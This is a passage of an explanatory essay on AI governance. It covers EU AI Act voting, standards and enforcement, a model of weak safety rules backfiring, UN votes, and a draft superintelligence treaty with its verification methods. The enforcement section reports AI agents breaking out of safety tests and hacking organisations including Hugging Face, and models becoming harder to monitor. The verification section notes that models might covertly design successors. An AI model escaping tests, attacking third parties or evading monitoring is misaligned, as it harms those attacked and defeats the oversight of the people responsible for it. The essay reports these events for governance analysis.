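The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council, which has one minister from each government, also had to approve it, by a qualified majority. This requires at least 55 per cent of the governments, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Thirteen governments can therefore block a law whatever their populations. A smaller group can block one only if it represents more than 35 per cent of the population and has at least four members. The four-member minimum prevents three large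 countries from blocking a law on their own.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. The three have about 47 per cent of the Union's population, but they needed a fourth government to block the law. France and Germany also had developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The compromise kept binding duties, limited the heaviest ones to the most capable models and allowed companies to use a code of practice to show that they comply. The ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024.

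A majority could thus have imposed the Act on reluctant governments, but did not have to. As with the Montreal Protocol, the prospect of losing a vote may have made those governments more willing to compromise.

An outvoted government would have had few ways to resist. The AI Act applies in every member state without needing a national law. A government can ask the Union's Court of Justice to annul a law, but the law normally applies during the case. For general-purpose models, the European Commission, the Union's executive, deals with the companies itself through its AI Office, so a reluctant government has little to obstruct. This part of the Act resembles Macé and Treibich's model, in which whatever passes takes effect automatically. National authorities enforce much of the rest. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)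 warns that effective enforcement also depends on governments designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

### Votes on technical standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards. The organisations' members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, including Britain. Experts, many of whom work for companies, draft each standard, and the national bodies then vote on it. Larger countries' votes carry more weight, and a standard must win a qualified majority to pass.

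Since a 2022 reform, only national bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The reform was mainly a response to a third organisation, ETSI, in which companies, including some headquartered outside Europe, can vote directly.

A national body that loses the vote must still publish the standard as its own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Doing this is much easier than giving up a profitable product, so majority rule does little to discourage compliance. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but the vote decides what their easiest way to comply with the law will be. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Any other company has to prove in its own way that it meets them.

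The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025, they decided that a delayed draft could skip the final vote if the national bodies had already approved it in an earlier one. This saves time but gives national bodies one chance to reject a draft instead of two. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft on quality management was the first to reach the national bodies, also in October 2025.

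### A code that companies can refuse

A voluntary Code of Practice substitutes for the missing standards for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Kroet (2025) reported that the code had 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the list in 2025, and none of the large Chinese developers has joined since.

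Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. A year later, Meta signed the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act, unlike a member in Barrett's models, which escapes the obligation by not signing. The company loses only a convenient way of showing that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they then face the same treatment.

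Refusing to sign the Code is therefore not good evidence that a company means to break the law. Meta may have judged that explaining its own methods would be less burdensome than adopting someone else's. Signing does not prove compliance either, and the Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code. In the first months, the Commission would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

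### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Under the Act, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

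Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a company to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

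The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, so they faced scrutiny even though they had not signed the Code. A request is not an accusation, but a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

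The first serious test of the rules concerns the AI agents that broke out of safety tests and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to both the AI Office and the public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the European Union, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

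The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in early December who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules.

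Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over models that a company uses only internally. Such models give a company the hidden capabilities that made pacing so difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

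Detecting violations is a weakness even where the law is clear. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the Union to build the capacity to check. One of the three, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could do more than additional inspectors to expose a skipped test, since a company's employees already know where to look.

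The Commission may also have a long time to impose fines. Draft rules described by Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would normally give it five years, but each of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that hides a violation would then have to keep it hidden for a long time. However, a fine imposed several generations of models later does little to deter a company racing for a lead now.

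### A deadline that moved

The Union postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission announced. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, six days before the original 2026 date.

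Unfinished technical standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the new date to when the standards were ready, with a final deadline as a backstop. That would have given companies whose experts were drafting the standards a reason to work slowly. The final law removed that incentive by setting fixed dates, although a second postponement remains possible if the standards are late again.

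A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained less than a competitor that waited in the hope of a delay. If companies conclude that deadlines will be postponed, fewer will prepare for the next one, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for postponing it too. Maskin and Moore's analysis of renegotiation points to the same danger, since a threat works badly when everyone expects to renegotiate it.

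The governments also used the Omnibus to make the law stricter, adding a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A group also needs to be able to amend an AI standard as the technology changes, or the standard would soon be out of date. But because the rule can change, a developer weighing the cost of compliance has to guess what it will be as well as whether others will follow it.

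### A minimum that makes products less safe

The duties of general-purpose model developers were already set to begin before those of companies that build high-risk applications, and the postponement widened the gap. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) shows why it matters which of the two a rule covers. For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. If the law sets a minimum level of safety only for the finished product, the first company may do less to make its model safe because it knows the second will have to make up the difference.

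In the paper's model, the model maker first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the application firm then adds to both. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the finished product. In the main example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, the companies split it equally, and a company that adds *x* units pays *x*². Performance works the same way. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point adding more would cost it more than the 0.5 it earns per unit. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

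Now suppose the law requires a level of 0.4 in the finished product. The product already exceeds this, so the rule looks harmless. But if the model maker stops investing in safety, the application firm must add 0.4 by itself. The model maker saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The following table applies the same formulas to other rules:

| Minimum for the model maker | Minimum for the finished product | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Application firm's payoff |
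|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | No further requirement | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, a minimum safety level that applies only to the finished product lowers safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the model maker would lose more revenue than it saved. Above it, the product is safer than it would be without a rule, but the application firm pays for all of the safety.

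If the two companies could vote on these rules, the model maker would support either of the minimums that apply only to the finished product, and the application firm would oppose both. The application firm would support a minimum for the model maker alone, and the model maker would oppose it. The only rule in the table that both would support is the last one, which doubles safety and leaves each better off. Without a regulator, they could not keep such an agreement, because the application firm would do better by adding only 0.25 once the model maker had done its part.

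Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum safety standard for the application firm will backfire if costs are quadratic, both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, and investing in one does not make the other too expensive. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue did not remove the problem in their simulations.

The proof also assumes that there is one model maker and one application firm, without competitors, and that customers pay more for safer products. Both companies are assumed to obey the minimum or withdraw, so neither cheats. The proof also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, which is probably the least realistic assumption for the worst dangers. A firm that makes medical software can add checks on what the software tells doctors, but it cannot protect the underlying model from theft, so even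 a strict minimum for that firm could not make up for a model maker that neglected security. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

The AI Act has duties for both kinds of company, but after the postponement, most duties for high-risk applications will start more than two years after those for general-purpose models. This order is safer in Laufer and colleagues' model, because a minimum for the model maker alone never backfires. Two minimums can still backfire if the model maker's is too low. The Union would therefore be taking a risk if it enforced the application rules strictly from December 2027 while accepting weak evidence from the developers of the underlying models.

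### The asylum seekers of 2015

Several governments once ignored a decision that the Council made under the same voting rule. In September 2015, when hundreds of thousands of people were arriving in Greece and Italy, interior ministers voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained. A decision earlier that month had covered another 40,000 people.

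By the time the last transfers were complete, governments had relocated about 34,700 people, or 22 per cent of the combined target of 160,000. This overstates the disobedience. Fewer people qualified than the ministers had expected, and they later allowed governments to use 54,000 of the places for Syrian refugees from Turkey instead. The Commission calculated that about 96 per cent of the eligible applicants had found a place. The figures for individual countries are more revealing:

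| Government | Vote | People allocated under both decisions | People relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | About 1,980 |
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | About 730 |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 |
| Poland | In favour | 6,182 | 0 |

Finland declined to support the decision but almost filled its quota. Poland voted for it, but a new government took office two months later and refused to carry it out. In both cases, the vote was a poor predictor of compliance. Supporters with large quotas, including France, also fell short, partly because too few people were eligible. France relocated about a quarter of its allocation.

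Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision and lost in September 2017. The Commission then sued Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic for not carrying it out. On 2 April 2020, the Court ruled that all three had broken EU law. They had argued that they were responsible for public order and security, but the Court held that this did not entitle them to reject the whole scheme without examining individual cases.

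The scheme had expired two and a half years earlier. A first judgment of this kind only establishes that a government has broken the law. To obtain a fine, the Commission must normally go back to court and show that the government has not complied with the judgment, and by 2020 there was nothing left to comply with. The three governments paid no fine. Everyone could count the people relocated, so violations were certain to be detected, but the penalty for them was close to zero.

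### Why governments are harder to bind than companies

The Commission can threaten to shut an AI developer out of the European market. If access to that market is worth more to the developer than compliance costs, the developer will comply even with a rule it would have voted against. The Commission cannot make a similar threat against a member state, because the treaties contain no procedure for expelling one, and shutting out its companies would destroy the common market that the Union exists to protect.

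Governments can also gain support by refusing to comply. Poland's new governing party had campaigned against accepting refugees, so refusing them probably won it more support than it could lose from a court judgment years later. Chief executives seldom gain shareholders' support by incurring a fine of 3 per cent of turnover. A company can also usually comply by instructing its own staff, but relocation needed the cooperation of interior ministries, local authorities and the communities where people would live. Relocated people could then move on to another country, so even a willing government could not guarantee the result.

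Governments do sometimes respond to money. In June 2024, the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused, so the Commission began deducting the fine from the funds it sends to the country, but Hungary did not change its policy that year. The Union's newer migration law, adopted in 2024, lets a government contribute €20,000 for each person it declines to take. Poland and Hungary voted against that law too, and both said they would not accept relocated people.

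The difference between companies and governments is limited, because a company can leave the market. In 2024, Meta withheld an advanced model from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that leaves gives up its European sales but can develop the same model elsewhere, and Europeans remain exposed to any accident or attack that crosses borders. The threat of exclusion is strongest against companies that earn a lot in Europe and weakest against developers that give their models away or sell mainly at home.

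Powerful companies can also have a government behind them. Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, where Trump has accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies. If he answered a fine with tariffs, European exporters would bear part of the cost, and their governments would have a reason to press the Commission for leniency. In 2016, the Commission spared Spain and Portugal without any such threat from abroad.

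## United Nations votes and draft treaties on frontier AI

The United Nations General Assembly cannot fine an AI developer or withhold money from a member state, as the European Union can. Each of its 193 members has one vote, but except on the organisation's own budget and internal business, its resolutions are only recommendations, which outvoted governments can legally ignore. The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI bypasses the Assembly and puts the United States and China in charge.

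### What the Assembly's votes required

Since 2023, the Assembly and its committees have held several recorded votes on AI.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | Powers that opposed it | What it called for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India | A report on governments' views |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France | Human control of these systems |
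| Military uses of AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel | Informal talks in Geneva |
| Scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | United States | Appointment of 40 experts |

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that China abstained on the 2023 resolution about them. The full General Assembly adopted it seven weeks later by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A follow-up passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to more informal talks, but neither resolution required any country to give up a weapon.

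The resolution on nuclear command made stronger demands and won fewer votes. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the Assembly "demanded" human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Nine countries are believed to have such weapons, and six of them voted against. Most of the 118 countries that voted in favor had none. The United States, Britain and France had all declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so their votes against the resolution are not evidence that they plan to hand that decision to a machine. A government may object to a rule it already follows, for instance because it doesn't want the Assembly to set rules on the subject.

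The vote on the scientific panel did have an immediate effect, because it appointed 40 experts for three years to write annual assessments of AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to AP (2026). The American government called the panel an overreach but couldn't stop the appointments, and two Americans are among the 40. The General Assembly could make these appointments by itself, whereas a limit on training AI models would need the cooperation of the countries where developers train them.

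Support was much weaker when an Assembly committee voted on AI governance again in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and reports objections from the European Union as well as the United States. The draft came from Russia and supported the work of the panel and a related global dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Many governments that wanted the panel in February were thus unwilling to support the Russian draft.

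### One state can block, but it stays in the room

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under a weapons convention with 128 members that decides by consensus. In November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a set of rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Russian objections to the procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings that week.

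A majority of countries could write a stronger treaty outside talks that require consensus. In 2017, a United Nations conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of its 95 signatories has nuclear weapons (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Campaigners against landmines also left consensus talks and obtained a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined it.

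The landmine ban still had an effect, because many of the countries that joined had landmines to destroy. A similar treaty could stop dozens of countries from buying autonomous weapons. It would achieve much less for the most advanced AI models, which only a few countries can build. For those models, a weak treaty that the leading countries join may be worth more than a strict one they reject, provided it imposes some obligations. The military powers have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but they have agreed mainly to continue the discussions.

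### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty, written on the assumption that world leaders have become much more afraid of AI than they are now. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

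Any country could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, which could add others later. The Council would decide by consensus, including on the budget, inspections and amendments. A Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either Council member could veto its decisions. Other countries in the agreement could recommend amendments and take part in discussions by invitation, but could not vote.

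The agreement would therefore depend on the United States and China agreeing at almost every step. A majority of all the other members could not change a limit on its own, whereas a two-thirds majority can tighten existing controls under the Montreal Protocol. Either country could also keep the agreement from taking effect by not joining, as any country could under a minimum participation clause that requires everyone, because the drafters don't think a halt could work without both.

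Because the two members decide by consensus, either country can block any loosening or tightening of the limits. The director-general could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Tightening may be needed because better methods reduce the computation required for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If such progress continued in secret and one country vetoed any tightening, a training run at the legal limit would be as effective after three years as one 27 times larger would have been at the start.

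### Limits on computing and research

The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the level of leading Chinese models in 2025, would be illegal. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, while smaller runs would need no approval. A German company training a medium-sized chatbot would therefore need permission from both the United States and China, and either could refuse.

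To enforce the draft treaty, governments would have to find the AI chips. Within 120 days, every member would move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Their governments would update the register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

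The table gives the drafters' estimates of how long groups of different sizes would take to reach the main limit and how easily other countries could find them.

| Number of H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably within reach of intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult |
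| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

By the same arithmetic, a secret group of 130 chips could complete an illegal training run between two updates of the register. One such run would not be a catastrophe, since developers had already trained dozens of models above the limit by mid-2025. The drafters set the limit low partly to leave room for violations and for progress they could not prevent. But inspectors are least likely to find the smallest groups of chips that could exceed the limit.

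The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because limiting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. It bans work on better AI chips too. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Each country would have to punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. They acknowledge that a few people working with ordinary computers on a different kind of AI would be much harder to detect.

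### Inspecting and punishing a country with a veto

Under the draft AI treaty, routine monitoring would cover declared facilities. A member that suspected a secret facility could ask for a challenge inspection, which the other country would have to admit within 24 hours. This procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the voting rule is different. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The European Union uses the same kind of reverse voting for budget fines. The draft AI treaty instead requires the consensus of its Executive Council for a challenge inspection. It does not require an accused member to abstain, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory.

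Blocking an inspection would make a country look guilty but would not prove that it was. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret project. If it has one, it will block an inspection nine times in ten. If it doesn't, it will still block one time in five to protect military secrets. After it blocks an inspection, the chance that it has a secret project rises to one in three, which would alarm its rival but might not justify a harsh response.

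Vetoes could also block punishments. After finding a violation, the Council could call for sanctions, demand that a country give up chips or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on data centres. The United States or China would probably veto any such finding against itself. However, any member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, after trying milder measures if there was time. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but a Council member that had launched an unjustified strike could apparently veto the finding against itself.

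The United States and China, the two most important members, would have to deter each other from breaking the treaty, as in nuclear arms control. A threat to strike a small country's data centre may be believable, but a strike on American or Chinese territory could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would carry it out. The draft has more credible ways to put pressure on countries outside the agreement. Members would not normally sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could impose sanctions. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, which gives most governments a good reason to join.

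Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate such a treaty. That may be true of joining, but complying is a different choice. Let the value of a world that keeps the treaty be 1 and the value of extinction be 0. A leader thinks that a secret project would cause extinction with probability *c* and would otherwise give the country an advantage worth *W*. If nobody can detect the project, cheating looks worthwhile when

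(1 − *c*) × *W* > 1

*W* only has to exceed 1.11 if *c* is 10 per cent, but it has to exceed 10 if *c* is 90 per cent. A leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent could sincerely want everyone to stop and still be tempted to continue alone. The drafters call the advantage from cheating illusory, which makes sense given their much higher estimate of the danger. But the two governments would have to share a similar estimate or rely heavily on detecting cheating.

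### What inspectors could see

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how countries could check each other's claims about AI. They assume the violator is a government with plenty of money and skill, which rules out many methods that would work against an ordinary company.

Locating chips is the most practical task. A large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a small city. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on satellites to find data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A less intrusive option is to check a chip's location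 by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records and interviews with technicians would help find these chips, and a whistleblower could reveal what satellites and records miss.

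Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it is being used for. One method is for a data centre to record every job and show that too little computing time is left over for an illegal training run. If inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of the time on 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. To ensure that a run of that size would take at least a year, they would have to account for all but about 0.03 per cent of the time.

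The records could also be false, so inspectors would rerun some of the jobs. If a country hides a training run in 50 jobs that it describes as something else, and inspectors rerun a random 5 per cent of all jobs, they have a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trust, because the jobs may contain commercial or military secrets. The United States and China have no such computer.

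A simpler method would limit the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for combining many groups into a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. They also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that would check the chip's work without revealing its contents. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

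Much would stay hidden even then. Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking what an existing model is doing. If models become good enough to carry out AI research, they might be designing their successors in a data centre that appears to be answering ordinary questions. Tests of a model's abilities are also unreliable, and a country could submit a different model for testing from the one it uses. Secure hardware might prevent this substitution, but the tests would still be unreliable.

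Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods need years of further development. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the chip security that remote monitoring requires, and thought it would take another two to five years. Inspectors inside data centres can compensate for much of the missing technology, so better technology would mainly make an agreement less intrusive. It would also make governments more likely to accept one.

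### How a country leaves

A country may agree to limit its AI development only if it can leave the treaty when circumstances change, but if leaving is too easy, other members can't count on it to stay. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still take Protective Actions against it.

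Finke proposes easier terms for an agreement between China and the members of NATO. It would limit computing power for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

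A veto has opposite effects under the two proposals. Scher and colleagues' draft keeps the limits in place if the United States and China disagree, whereas under Finke's, disagreement after five years can end them. A country that wants to race could therefore refuse every condition and extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members might be enough instead. That would prevent one country from ending the limits by refusing, but a leading country outside the group might withdraw.

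Finke acknowledges that a known end date creates another difficulty, because companies that expect the limits to expire can prepare to expand as soon as they do. A short notice period also gives little protection if the departing country keeps its chips. By the estimates in the table, a country with 100,000 H100s could carry out a training run about a thousand times the limit within four months of leaving. The other members would know its intentions, but they would have to start their own preparations before it left.

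Arms-control treaties offer several precedents:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships until at least the end of 1936. Any member could then end the whole treaty with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date but allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted to build the missile defences that the treaty prohibited.
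- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 lasted 15 years, with possible extensions of five years and a right to withdraw at six months' notice.
- North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, then left in 2003 and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many members still don't recognise its departure.

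None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies how members would know the danger had passed. An AI agreement would need such a test more than most, because its supporters accept that the world would lose valuable technology while the limits lasted. Finke considers several tests, including the judgment of a council of experts and a period without serious AI accidents. A period without accidents is easier to check, but a few such years under strict limits would be little evidence of what would happen without them. A government that wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

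If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. Omitting it would make the agreement look stronger, but a determined country can leave even when others dispute its right to, as North Korea did.

### Votes weighted by power

Votes can also depend on how much each member contributes, as an alternative to a vote for every country or a veto for two. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. It can block the most important decisions alone because they require 85 per cent.

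In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) propose learning from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. They argue that Intelsat served both the United States and its allies better than an American system would have, and that a joint project to build human-level AI could do the same. When Intelsat began in 1964, members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States had 61 per cent of the vote, and no important decision could pass without its support.

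Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40 per cent. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the weighted votes or all but three governors, regardless of their weight. The second option meant that a member with 40 per cent could no longer block a decision alone.

Suppose a ten-member AI body gives the United States 40 per cent of the votes, China 20 per cent and each of the other eight members 5 per cent. The United States and China could pass a rule with the support of any two others. The other eight could also pass a rule to restrain both powers over their objections, because the second method requires only seven governors. The United States and China would then have to decide whether to obey it.

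Intelsat rarely faced this problem in its main work because it owned the satellites. A country that lost a vote on which satellite to buy had nothing to carry out. Intelsat had much less power to stop its members from doing something. They had to consult it before setting up competing international systems, but its conclusions were only recommendations. In 1984, President Reagan decided that private competitors were in America's national interest, and one of them launched its first satellite in 1988.

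Weighted voting could therefore suit an international laboratory that owned its computers and decided what to train on them, but it would be less suitable for a ban on training elsewhere. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite organisation. That did little harm, but a rival superintelligence project would be far more dangerous.

An older American proposal shows how hard it is to take a veto away from a great power. In 1946, the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and stopped Security Council members from vetoing the punishment of violators. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Scher and colleagues avoid that obstacle by letting both powers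 keep their vetoes, but this makes formal enforcement against either one weak.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

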